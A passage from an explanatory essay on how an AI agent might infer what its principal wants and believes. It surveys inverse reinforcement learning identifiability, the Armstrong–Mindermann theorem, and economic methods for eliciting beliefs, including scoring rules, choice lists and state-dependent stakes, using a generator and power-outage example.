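Researchers can drop the assumption of rational expectations if they replace it with another. The same survey describes how An, Hu and Xiao recover beliefs in problems with a fixed end by assuming that rewards and transition probabilities don't change over time. For problems without an end, they must assume that the principal has accurate beliefs about at least one state variable. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who weigh the cost of gathering information before they choose. It shows that choices can in principle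 reveal even false prior beliefs, but only after the analyst has identified the utilities. When the prior is unknown, the analyst can recover only certain features of one of the utilities.

Another fix is to choose one action in each state and assume its reward. If the observer also knows *p* and *β*, this supplies exactly the missing numbers. In Rawat and Rust's example of people reading serialised fiction, researchers set the reward for giving up the story to zero. That seems reasonable, since a reader who stops gets nothing more from the story.

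The same assumption can lead to a badly wrong reward in the generator example. Suppose the principal tries to start the generator because they dislike sitting in the dark, but the observer assumes that leaving it alone is worth zero whether the power is on or off. The observer then has to conclude that the principal likes the attempts themselves. The fitted reward will match the data exactly, but an agent that maximises it will have no reason to prevent outages, because they give the principal a chance to pull the cord.

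The third fix is to watch the principal in several environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a reward that is the same for every action explains any behaviour in any single environment. But an experimenter who can choose the environments freely needs only a few to remove the ambiguity caused by limited observation. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determines the reward up to a constant, as does behaviour under two different discount factors in the same environment. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition that two environments must meet for this.

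These results require the observer to know what the principal believes in each environment. Suppose a mechanic services the generator and the principal now tries it in 95% of the hours without power. An attempt must now be worth about 3, so the believed chance of success times its value is 4, up from 2. This fits the optimistic principal if they now think the generator is certain to start, and the needy one if they now put the chance at 0.5. The observer has learned that the believed chance doubled, but not what it was before or is now. In the full model, a second environment adds two observed numbers but four new unknown beliefs, so the gap between unknowns and observations grows.

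If the mechanic tells the principal that the chance is now 0.5, and the principal believes it, the observer can work out that success is worth 8 and that the earlier belief was 0.25. An observer who knows the principal's belief in one environment can therefore infer the belief in another, provided that the reward stays the same.

### Tennis players, whose reward is known

An observer who already knows the reward can instead infer the agent's beliefs from behaviour. In tennis, the observer nearly knows the reward, because the server presumably wants to win the *service game*, the run of points that one player serves.

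*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) studied whether top professionals served to the receiver's left, right or body. It assigned a value of one to winning the service game and zero to losing it. It then estimated which beliefs about each serve's success would make the players' choices sensible, and compared those beliefs with the actual success rates.

The players could have done much better. The paper estimates that the best sequence of serves would have raised Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, as long as Djokovic did not adapt. It attributes this shortfall mainly to the players' incorrect beliefs about which serves work, since their choices were close to optimal given the beliefs the model inferred.

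The inferred beliefs depend heavily on how far ahead the model assumes the players plan. Nadal won 78.6% of his service games against Roger Federer. If he was planning for the whole game, his serves imply beliefs under which he would win only 64.1%. If he was planning only for the current point, they imply 80.7%. The same serves therefore fit either a very pessimistic player or one who is about right overall but wrong about particular serves. For most pairs of players, models that assumed shorter planning horizons fitted better. The estimates also reflect more than belief, because a single set of probabilities had to fit both the choice of serves and the results of the points.

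Evidence conflicts on whether the players make mistakes at all. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, analysed nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were very close to those of optimal play. Anderson and colleagues think that earlier studies missed differences in success rates between serve directions because they ignored how one serve affects the next. When Anderson and colleagues ignored this too, they could reject equal success rates for only two of their ten main pairs of players.

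The reward may also be more complex than it looks. A player who enjoys winning points with a spectacular serve, or who is protecting a sore shoulder, cares where the ball goes. The method would treat that preference as a false belief.

### Any reward fits some planner

The methods so far assume that the principal chooses sensibly given their beliefs, perhaps with some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the principal is. They divide the principal into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the principal's biases and limitations, including false beliefs.

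Every reward function is provably compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. More observation can't help, because this holds even if the observer knows exactly what the principal would do in every situation.

This is unsurprising on its own, since the theorem allows any planner at all. Scientists often deal with such freedom by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

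- The principal values nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour anyway.
- The principal gets a reward of 1 for whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the highest immediate reward.
- The principal gets −1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the lowest immediate reward.

An agent that adopted the first explanation would have no reason to do anything for the principal. One that adopted the second would copy the principal, mistakes included, and one that adopted the third would avoid everything the principal does.

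In this argument, an explanation's simplicity depends on the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward together generate the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than one for the policy alone. Each absurd pair needs only the policy and a few extra instructions, so it is close to this minimum. A sensible pair must contain more information, such as how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what the principal will pay for chocolate and for wine, and the policy alone doesn't determine which of the principal's choices count as errors. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

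The opposite reward can also explain the same behaviour. In any sensible pair of planner and reward, we can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it again before acting. The behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer, but the new reward implies that the principal hates everything they seemed to want.

An agent in this position can't protect itself by being cautious. *Regret* is how much worse the agent does than the best possible policy for the principal's true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result that, whatever policy the agent follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible. For example, suppose one option is worth 1 and the other −1, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Always picking the same option risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 whichever option is better,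 and no other rule guarantees less.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob, who can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, is playing with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. Both explanations predict the call, but they assign her opposite rewards and different beliefs.

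### How far the theorem reaches

The regret bound describes the worst case over all possible rewards, including ones that nobody would attribute to a human. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is an informal conjecture by Armstrong and Mindermann, and it depends on a "reasonable" choice of programming language. But the result about the opposite reward doesn't depend on that conjecture, so an observer still can't tell from simplicity alone whether the principal wants something or wants to avoid it.

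An observer can rule out many explanations by assuming more about the planner. Suppose the principal's only defect is having false beliefs. The opposite reward still fits the generator example, but only if the principal enjoys the cost of an attempt (+1), dislikes having power (−4), and is sure that the generator will never start, so that an attempt is worth 1 − 0 · 4 = 1. The observer can rule this out by also assuming that people don't enjoy wasting fuel, or that someone who has often seen the generator start won't think it impossible.

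Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar conclusion but say that their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set of them, together with enough data, will be sufficient to infer what a person wants.

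Assumptions this modest may be enough to exclude absurd or reversed goals. But they will not separate the optimistic principal from the needy one, because both want power, dislike wasting fuel and have plausible beliefs. To tell them apart, the observer needs either evidence of what the principal believes or an assumption about it.

Assumptions about the planner may also be wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says the standard models of behaviour are known to be wrong in most applications. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives exactly how far a principal's behaviour may depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes faulty. We can then ask whether a false assumption is still accurate enough for a particular job.

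### Predicting behaviour in an unfamiliar environment

Even a principal with a known goal and accurate beliefs about familiar situations can be hard to predict in a new one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how hard this prediction is in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They discuss AI systems, but their argument applies to any decision-maker who acts on a model of the world. They assume that the observer knows the decision-maker's goal, and that the decision-maker's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer doesn't know the causal model behind those beliefs.

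Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. An observer wants to predict its choice for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a healthy level. In the existing data, 40% of patients had healthy blood pressure without the drug. All of these did well on treatment 1, and half did well on treatment 0. The data don't show how the other 60% would have done with healthy blood pressure. The AI may therefore expect a success rate anywhere from 40% to 100% with treatment 1, and from 20% to 80% with treatment 0. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the data equally well but lead to different choices of treatment.

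The general test for a known change works the same way. An observer can rule out a decision only if some other decision is better under every model the decision-maker could have that fits the data. Ruling out decisions is easier if the new conditions were already common in the old data, or if the observer has watched the decision-maker in several environments. It is harder if the observer is unsure about the goal. If the decision-maker's own measure of health agrees with the observed one in at least 90% of the cases where the patient did well, the bounds in the example get somewhat wider. If nothing links the two measures, the data do not narrow down the choice.

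The bounds also disappear if the decision-maker hears that something has changed but the observer doesn't know what the decision-maker thinks the change is. Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour then can't rule out any decision. In the outage example, a principal who hears only that "the grid has been upgraded" may expect fewer outages, or more while the new equipment settles in. Their past use of the generator doesn't show which they expect, so the agent would have to ask.

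## Asking for beliefs: scoring rules, price lists and how they fail

If an agent needs to know how likely its principal thinks an outage is, it can ask. Economists call any procedure for getting people to report a belief or preference *elicitation*, and have long argued over whether to pay for accurate answers. Payment gives people a reason to think carefully and tell the truth. But it also turns the question into a bet, and bets left the principal's beliefs unclear in the first place.

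### From a plain question to a paid one

The simplest method is to ask the principal directly, "How likely is a power outage here tomorrow, from 0 to 100%?" This takes a few seconds and needs no formula or assumption about how the principal feels about risk. But it relies on the principal to think about the question and answer honestly without any reward for doing so.

The *quadratic scoring rule*, which dates from 1950, rewards accuracy with money. The principal reports a probability *r* and receives, in dollars:

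- 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the power fails
- 1 − *r*² if it doesn't

If the principal's true belief is *p*, the expected payment works out as

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *r* = *p*, so an honest report earns the most on average. Economists call a payment formula with this property a *proper scoring rule*. It works only for people who are *risk-neutral*, meaning they value a gamble at its average payoff. A report of 0.5 pays 75 cents whatever happens, which attracts anyone who dislikes risk. For example, someone who believes 0.8 and whose utility is the square root of the payment does best by reporting about 0.74.

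Healy's lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, updated in March 2026, list three ways to deal with people's attitudes to risk. Researchers can keep the payments so small that risk hardly matters, measure each person's attitude to risk and correct for it, or pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, so that people care only about their chance of winning.

The *choice list*, also known as a multiple price list, takes this last approach. It asks the principal to choose between two options in each of 100 rows:

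- Option A is 8 dollars if the power fails tomorrow.
- Option B is 8 dollars with a known chance, which is 1% in the first row, 2% in the next, and so on up to 100%.

The computer then draws one row at random and carries out the principal's choice in that row. A principal who puts the chance of an outage at 10% should choose A in the rows below 10% and B in the rows above. The point where they switch is their *matching probability*. If they answer as if the chance of an outage were 20% and the computer draws the 15% row, they get what they believe is a 10% chance of the prize when they could have had 15%.

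Risk attitude doesn't affect the choices because both options offer the same prize. In *Explaining the BDM*, Healy points out that the list requires only that people never choose a gamble plainly worse than another on offer. (BDM stands for Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, who devised the method behind the list.) To avoid the tedium of going through a hundred rows, the principal can type in a single number and let the software fill in the list.

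The *binarized scoring rule* combines the two ideas by using the quadratic formula to set the chance of winning the prize instead of an amount of money. The principal wins 8 dollars with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the power fails and 1 − *r*² if it doesn't. Risk attitude no longer matters, but the principal has to combine their belief about the outage with the stated chances and care only about the overall chance of winning. Healy notes that the choice list doesn't require this. The binarized rule is also harder to explain, so researchers often let people move a slider and see how both chances change.

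The table gives the chances of winning for someone who knows that the event has a probability of 0.8.

| Report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance of winning if it doesn't | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Misreporting a belief costs almost nothing. With a prize of 8 dollars, someone who believes the probability is 0.8 loses 8 cents on average by reporting 0.7 and 32 cents by reporting 0.6. Reporting 0.7 also raises their chance of winning in the less likely case from 36% to 51%, which may appeal to someone who hates losing then.

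The choice list has even weaker incentives. The chance of winning is (1 + *p*²)/2 − (*r* − *p*)²/2, so the same two errors cost 4 and 16 cents. Changing the formula wouldn't help much, because Healy shows that any other scoring rule that pays in chances of the same prize must, for some beliefs, penalize small errors less than the binarized rule does. To make errors more expensive, researchers have to offer a bigger prize or ask a coarser question.

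### When explaining the payment makes answers worse

Researchers usually can't tell whether a reported belief is honest, because they don't know what the person believes. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson got around this by telling participants the right answer. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or a blue urn, and participants knew the chance of red, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. Their first task was to report that number under the binarized rule, with an $8 prize.

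Every group had about 60 people and heard that accurate answers gave them the best chance of winning. The groups differed in what else they learned about the payment. The table shows how often their reports differed from the number they had just seen.

| What participants learned about the payment | False reports overall | When the chance was 50% | At other chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% |
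| Also a short verbal description of the rule | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Also the exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Also a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |

Showing people the exact chances nearly doubled the rate of false reports. In that group, 85% of participants gave at least one, and the average error in false reports was about 17 percentage points. False reports also tended towards 50%. When the true chance was not 50%, 54% of them fell between the truth and 50%, and only 33% between the truth and the nearer extreme. One participant explained that answering 50% secured a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was.

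Another group was given no details at first but saw, after each round, the chance of winning their reports had earned. Their false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two. Danz and colleagues also asked 162 people to choose directly among the pairs of winning chances, without mentioning beliefs. Most didn't choose the pair with the best overall odds, and they too leaned towards pairs with similar chances in both cases. This suggests that the payments themselves led people to misreport. The calculator helped, so part of the problem was difficulty in combining the chances, but many people still misreported when they had it.

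The quadratic rule did no better. Details of its payments raised false reports from 26% to 39%.

To see whether this could mislead researchers, Danz and colleagues repeated Niederle and Vesterlund's study of gender and competition, which had found that men choose to compete more often than equally capable women, partly because they are more confident of winning. In the new version, participants added up numbers, chose whether to be paid per answer or to enter a four-person tournament, and reported how likely they thought they were to rank first.

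Among the 74 participants who saw no payment details, women put their chance of ranking first 15 points lower than men with the same performance did. Controlling for these beliefs cut the gender gap in tournament entry from 26 points to 15, in line with the original study. Among the 68 who saw the details, the confidence gap was only 4 points and not statistically significant, and controlling for beliefs didn't reduce the entry gap. A researcher with only this second set of data would have concluded that differences in confidence didn't contribute to the entry gap. The samples are small, but the difference between the two groups is what we would expect if the payment details had pulled men's more extreme answers towards the centre.

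### How solid is the evidence against paying?

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original laboratory data and found the same pull towards the centre, which supports the original analysis but adds no new participants. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, attempted a replication with new participants and aimed to recruit 140 people at a conference, but recruited only 8, too few to draw a conclusion.

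Healy, the main dissenter, reports that he couldn't reproduce the result with about 500 American adults online. In a related study that he and Kagel ran over Zoom, 97% of individuals who saw the binarized rule's payments answered an easy question correctly, compared with 92% of those who saw no details. On another easy question, those who saw the payments did worse, with 85% answering correctly compared with 94%.

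Healy and Kagel also had participants answer in pairs and agree on a number in a chat window, then read the chats for signs of gaming. Ten pairs under the binarized rule used the payment display to help choose a number, compared with one pair under the choice list. Hardly anyone under either method knowingly reported a number they didn't believe. Healy suspects that the Pittsburgh design made errors more likely, because participants clicked on a slider instead of typing a number and may have overlooked the stated chance, which changed on every screen.

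He then tried a payment rule that rewards lying. Under this *linear* rule, anyone who thinks an event is more likely than not can expect to earn the most by reporting 100%. In preliminary results from more than 30 participants, only one person mentioned this in the chat, and their partner dismissed the idea. Individuals gave only a few more answers of 0 and 100 than usual. Many people seem to answer honestly because they are asked to, regardless of the payment rule.

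If so, complicated payments may mostly add confusion. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared the binarized rule and a BDM method with a plain unpaid question. Both paid methods took people more time and effort. The binarized rule produced systematically larger errors than the plain question, even among people who were good with probabilities. The BDM method also reduced accuracy, but by less, and people with better numerical skills handled it better.

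Danz and colleagues cite several older studies in which well-designed payments produced better answers than no payment. Other studies compare paid methods with each other. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, confirmed an earlier finding that the binarized rule outperforms the quadratic one. Holt and Smith (2016), in *Belief Elicitation with a Synchronized Lottery Choice Menu*, found that a two-stage choice list gave more correct answers and smaller errors than either the quadratic rule or a BDM pricing procedure. But lists may have the same problem that Danz and colleagues found. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, reports that explaining the incentives of a BDM method also increased false reports, because people misunderstood the incentives.

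Much of this research uses urns and dice because researchers need to know the right answer. That makes it a poor guide to questions that take effort. A principal estimating the chance of an outage may have to recall how often the power failed last winter, and a payment might persuade them to bother. Consistent with this, Healy found that people who saw no payment details did as well as the others on easy questions but worst on hard ones, perhaps because the details helped people concentrate.

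### Which quantity to ask for

Current advice favours the choice list among paid methods. In *Belief elicitation and learning*, Holt (2026) argues that economists should stop trying to fix the quadratic rule, and he counts the binarized version as one such fix. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy recommends a list with a single switching point. Researchers explain the list in the opening instructions or an optional pop-up window and needn't show it on the decision screen. For details, he refers readers to "Belief Elicitation: A User's Guide", a handbook chapter he and Greg Leo published in December 2025.

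Healy also advises asking for the probability of a single event rather than a frequency. "How likely is an outage tomorrow?" has one number as its answer. If asked "On what share of days next year will there be an outage?", a principal who thinks 1%, 2% and 5% are all possible has to decide whether to report the most likely figure, the middle one or the average. People's answers to the two kinds of question are inconsistent under probability theory, so a researcher has to choose one kind.

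If the agent needs an estimate of a quantity, such as how many hours an outage would last, Healy warns against asking for the average, because people have to calculate it and rewarding an accurate answer requires extra assumptions. He suggests asking for the most likely value and paying a prize if the guess is close enough. Another way is to find the median with a list, where each line offers a choice between a 50% chance of the prize and a bet that wins the prize if the outage lasts at least one hour, two hours and so on.

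Danz and colleagues question whether people hold exact probabilities. They suggest coarser questions, such as whether a probability is above or below 30%, which allow a bigger penalty for a wrong answer. A coarse question is enough in the outage example. If the insurer offers cover at 5 and the true probability of an outage is 1%, buying is worthwhile when 0.01 · *m* · 95 is more than 0.99 · 5, so *m*, the relative value of a dollar during an outage, must be above about 5.2. Since the principal would pay at most 10 for the cover, *m* can be that high only if they think the probability of an outage is below about 2%. So the agent can ask, "Do you expect an outage more or less often than one day in fifty?"

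An exact figure would also be fragile, because the agent's estimate of *m* would roughly halve if the principal said 2% instead of 1%. Pairs A and B are only nine points apart, so an error of the size that Danz and colleagues observed would be more than enough to make the agent mistake one pair for the other.

### Paying a principal who has a stake

In the urn experiments, participants had no reason to care which urn the computer picked, but a principal who needs money in an outage does care about the state they are reporting on. Take the principal of pair B, who thinks an outage has a 1% chance and values a dollar eleven times as much when one happens. If the agent pays them by the quadratic rule, they will choose the report *r* that maximises

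0.01 · 11 · (1 − (1 − *r*)²) + 0.99 · (1 − *r*²).

Raising *r* brings in more money in an outage and less otherwise. The best report balances the two:

0.01 · 11 · (1 − *r*) = 0.99 · *r*, and so *r* / (1 − *r*) = 11 · (0.01 / 0.99) = 1/9.

The solution is *r* = 0.10. The principal of pair A also reports 0.10, but truthfully, so an agent that trusts the report will mistake B for A.

Paying in chances of a prize doesn't help. Under the binarized rule, the calculation is the same because the prize is worth eleven times as much in an outage. In the choice list, the bet on an outage is worth 0.01 · 11 = 0.11 to this principal, in units of the prize's value in normal times. A known chance *k* of the same prize is worth *k* · (0.11 + 0.99), because the principal might win it in either state. The two are equal when *k* is 0.10. Smaller payments make risk aversion negligible, but even a cent is worth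 eleven times as much in an outage.

The distortion can be much larger than nine points. Tsakas derives the general formula for the wife whose paralysed husband may recover. If she gives him a 10% chance of recovering but values money 81 times as much if he recovers as if he doesn't, the quadratic rule leads her to report 90%.

Most paid methods share this flaw because every report is a choice among acts. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 0.10 pays 19 cents in an outage and 99 cents otherwise, while reporting 0.01 pays about 2 cents in an outage and almost a dollar otherwise. These are bets on an outage, just like the insurance. Every belief–utility pair that explains the principal's purchases has *p* · *m* / (1 − *p*) equal to 1/9, so all of them predict a report of 10%. The agent could have worked out that report from the price the principal was willing to pay for insurance, so it learns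 nothing by paying for it. Tsakas finds the same problem in almost all existing paid methods, and *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas 2021) notes that applied researchers often overlook it.

Explaining the payment better can make the problem worse here. A principal of type B who ignores the payment will say 1%, and one who understands it perfectly will say 10%. One who half understands it could say anything in between, or move towards 50%, as the participants in Pittsburgh did. An answer of 10% may therefore reflect an honest belief, a stake in the outcome or a misunderstanding of the rule.

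Existing investments cause similar trouble. Suppose a principal owns shares that would fall in value during an outage. Overstating the chance of an outage raises the principal's payment if one happens, which would offset some of the loss on the shares, so a cautious principal has reason to overstate it. In *Eliciting beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2013) studied financial stakes and hedging in theory and in an experiment, and found that risk-averse people distort their reports in complex ways under proper scoring rules. Tsakas adds that small investors often copy the forecasts of large ones without knowing what the large ones own. But Healy lists two laboratory studies, one by Armantier and Treich, that found little or no hedging between tasks, though people may be more attentive when their own savings are involved.

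### When an unpaid answer is better, and when it is worse

If the principal is not paid for an answer, there is no reward that would be worth more in an outage, so the principal of pair B has no financial reason to say anything but 1%. The agent can combine that answer with the insurance purchase to infer that *m* is 11. When a principal's stake is mainly financial, the agent can therefore learn things from a plain question that it could not learn by using a carefully designed payment.

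But people can also have their own reasons to misreport. Democrats and Republicans, for example, give very different probabilities for who will win an election. They may really disagree, or they may be cheering for their side. Similarly, most people report that they drive better than average, which may be a sincere belief or an attempt to look good. Tsakas (2021) observes that the difference matters to insurers, because people who truly overrate their driving may take more risks than people who only boast about it.

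Paying people for accuracy makes misreporting costly, but the cost may be too low to deter it. Under the binarized scoring rule with an 8-dollar prize, overstating a candidate's chances by ten percentage points costs 8 cents on average, which a loyal supporter may gladly pay. Tsakas notes that people often misreport their beliefs even when researchers pay them to be truthful.

Principals also have a motive to misstate their beliefs when the agent will act on the answer. A principal who fears that the agent will cancel the insurance if they say 1% may say 10% to be safe. Even when the answer is unpaid, the principal may use it to influence what the agent does. The agent can weaken this motive by explaining that it also considers how much the principal would need the money.

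Tsakas's 2021 paper offers a check on paid reports that takes just one more choice. It needs something the agent can do that everyone agrees would change the odds, such as having the trees along the power line trimmed. After a report under the binarized rule, the principal chooses between two coin tosses:

- In the "together" toss, heads brings both the prize and the trimming, and tails brings neither.
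- In the "apart" toss, heads brings the prize without the trimming, and tails brings the trimming without the prize.

The prize and the trimming each have a 50% chance in both tosses, so the tosses differ only in whether the prize comes with a lower risk of an outage. The principal of pair B values money most in an outage, so they will choose "apart", which pays the prize when the trees are untrimmed. This choice shows that their report of 10% was too high. The principal of pair A has no stake and will be indifferent. The check shows the direction of the distortion but not its size, and it depends on the principal following the incentives closely, which the Pittsburgh participants often failed to do.

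An AI agent would probably ask about a principal's beliefs in conversation, but recent research on language models and elicitation has mostly studied the models' own probabilities. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) tests them as a cheap substitute for human experts and finds them systematically overconfident. Even a well-calibrated model would estimate only how likely an outage is, not how likely the principal thinks it is.

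*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test of whether a language model acts on the probabilities it states, and the idea could apply to people too. Suppose an agent asks its principal each morning for the probability of an outage and watches whether they buy cover against one that day. On days when the principal says 10%, outages should be no more common when they buy than when they don't. If they are more common, the principal is acting on something that the stated probability leaves out. However, the test can't detect answers that are too high because of a constant stake. A principal who always values money eleven times as much in an outage, and whose answers shift accordingly, will report 10% when they believe 1% and about 37% when they believe 5%. Each answer still corresponds to exactly one belief, so their purchases reveal nothing more about the chance of an outage.

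## Choice designs that identify beliefs despite a stake

When a principal has a stake in whether an outage occurs, paying them for accuracy distorts their answers, and without payment they may not answer honestly. The agent can still learn the principal's beliefs from their choices if it observes more than ordinary bets on an outage.

### Telling the principal the odds

The simplest design is to change what the principal believes and see whether their choices change. In the outage example, the agent passes on the grid operator's figure of 1% and asks again how much the principal would pay for 100 dollars of cover. A principal who accepts the figure and would still pay 10 dollars fits pair B, while one who would now pay at most 1 dollar fits pair A.

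Answers in between are informative too. Once the principal believes a known probability *q*, their highest price *w* leaves only one unknown, the relative value of a dollar in an outage:

*m* = *w* · (1 − *q*) / (*q* · (100 − *w*))

If the principal would now pay 5, *m* is about 5.2, and the earlier price of 10 implies that they used to believe the chance of an outage was about 2%. The agent may not need this old belief, because if the principal has accepted the true figure, the new price already reflects it and the agent can use that price.

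Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, describe a football fan who can watch a game in an open stadium or at home on television. The fan will go to the stadium only if the forecast chance of rain is below 10%. At exactly 10% the two options are equally good, so avoiding a soaking must be worth nine times as much to the fan as being in the stadium on a dry day. If the fan sets off for the stadium without hearing a forecast, we can conclude that they think rain is less than 10% likely.

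This works only if the principal believes the operator's figure. Suppose a principal of type A averages the operator's 1% and their own 10% to get 5.5%. They will pay up to 5.50, and an agent that thinks they accepted the 1% will infer that *m* is about 5.8. That is just high enough for the agent to buy cover at 5, which it was supposed to avoid.

To check for distrust, the agent can give figures for two days, say 1% for a calm day and 5% for a stormy one. If the principal accepts both figures, the ratio *w* / (100 − *w*) must be about 5.2 times as high on the stormy day, whatever the value of *m*.

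| Principal | Highest price at 1% | Highest price at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Type A, accepts the figures | 1 | 5 |
| Type B, accepts the figures | 10 | 37 |
| Type A, ignores the figures | 10 | 10 |
| Type A, gives the figures half weight | 5.50 | 7.50 |
| Type A, thinks the true odds are 11 times the operator's | 10 | 37 |

The check exposes a principal who ignores or half believes the operator, but not one who thinks the operator always understates the odds by the same factor, because that belief has exactly the same effect on prices as a greater need for money. The agent could ask this principal what they now think the chance of a power failure is, or show them how often the power failed after past forecasts of 1%.

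The news may also change how much the principal needs the money. If the operator explains that new equipment fails less often but takes longer to repair, a principal who fully believes this may still pay 10, because a longer outage would cost them more.

A public lottery would leave less room for doubt. If the operator had to cut off one street in a hundred tomorrow and chose it by public draw, the principal would know that their chance of being cut off was 1%. Their price for cover would then reveal *m*, as long as a planned cut did them as much harm as an accident. Operators seldom hold such lotteries, but the agent can ask the principal to imagine one.

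### Choices under imaginary odds

Suppose the agent asks, "If a coin toss decided whether you had an outage tomorrow, what is the most you would pay for 100 dollars of cover?" The principal of pair A would say 50 dollars, and the principal of pair B would say about 92. The agent can work out *m* from the answer, and then work out the principal's belief from their actual purchases.

The theory in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) combines a person's actual preferences with those the person would have under a hypothetical probability distribution, and requires the two to be consistent. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices*, a 2000 paper in *Management Science*, argues that this theory doesn't guarantee a unique belief because the choice of hypothetical distribution is arbitrary. It finds that a related system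 by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one.

In Karni and Schmeidler's 1980 version, people also compare prospects that give the states different probabilities, such as a 2% chance of an outage with cover and a 1% chance without it. From these comparisons the analyst derives a utility *u*(*x*, *s*) for each prize *x* in each state *s*. From real choices the analyst derives a second number, *w*(*x*, *s*), in which probability and utility are still mixed. A consistency axiom requires, roughly, that if two acts differ in only one state, the person ranks them the same way in both settings. It follows that

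*w*(*x*, *s*) = *c*(*s*) · *u*(*x*, *s*) + *d*(*s*)

and the probability of each state is its *c*(*s*) divided by the sum of them all. In the outage example, the principal's purchases show that a dollar in an outage counts for 1/9 as much as a dollar otherwise. If their hypothetical answers show that it is worth 11 times as much, the ratio of the two *c*'s is 1/99, and the belief is 1%.

The axiom doesn't guarantee that the hypothetical answers have the right scale. A principal who underestimates how badly they would need money in an outage, and answers as if *m* were 5, would still rank acts consistently, but the agent would infer a belief of 2.2%. Karni and Schmeidler admit that some comparisons are hard to imagine as real choices, such as being at the stadium in the rain or in the living room in sunshine, but they reply that people do make similar choices. For example, someone who cancels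 a flight in bad weather and travels by land has chosen between different chances of surviving the trip.

Their method also needs a prize that matters to the person in every state. If the election expert wouldn't care about money after a win by the candidate she dreads, she wouldn't care about it in a hypothetical question about that win either, so the analyst would have to offer her something else.

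Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, whose two-currency example showed how bets can mislead, let people compare lotteries in different states. An agent could ask whether the principal would rather have 100 dollars during an outage or 1,000 dollars on a normal day. But the principal has to compare only the value of the two sums, ignoring how much they dislike the outage itself. A coin toss helps here too. If it makes an outage and a normal day equally likely in both options, and only the timing of the money differs, the dislike cancels out. The principal of pair A would then be indifferent between 100 dollars in an outage and 100 dollars on a normal day, and the principal of pair B between 100 dollars in an outage and 1,100 dollars on a normal day.

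Baccelli argued in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that any complete solution to the problem of stakes must use preferences that go beyond choices, as these methods do. An AI agent can ask the principal about these preferences, but it has to trust that the principal would act as they say.

### Very large payments

Karni (1999) and Jaffray and Karni (1999) proposed ways to elicit beliefs from people with a stake in the outcome by offering them huge sums. Tsakas explains that these mechanisms assume the utility of money has an upper limit in each state, and that the beliefs they elicit approach the true ones only as the payments grow without bound.

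Suppose the principal's stake is an existing holding of shares that would lose 1,000 dollars in an outage. This loss strongly affects how they bet on an outage when the bet is 100 dollars. It has almost no effect when they stand to win or lose a billion dollars and their utility has levelled off at both extremes. But if a dollar is always worth eleven times as much to them in an outage, however many dollars they have, a larger bet doesn't reduce the effect of that difference on how they bet.

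The experimenter must either pay out these sums or ask people to imagine them, a drawback Karni acknowledged. Jaffray and Karni proposed a second mechanism, in which the experimenter first finds out what the person's hidden holdings pay in each state and then elicits beliefs in the usual way. This avoids the huge payments but requires a lot of data, and it doesn't cover personal concerns such as a husband's health.

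### Principals who can influence the event

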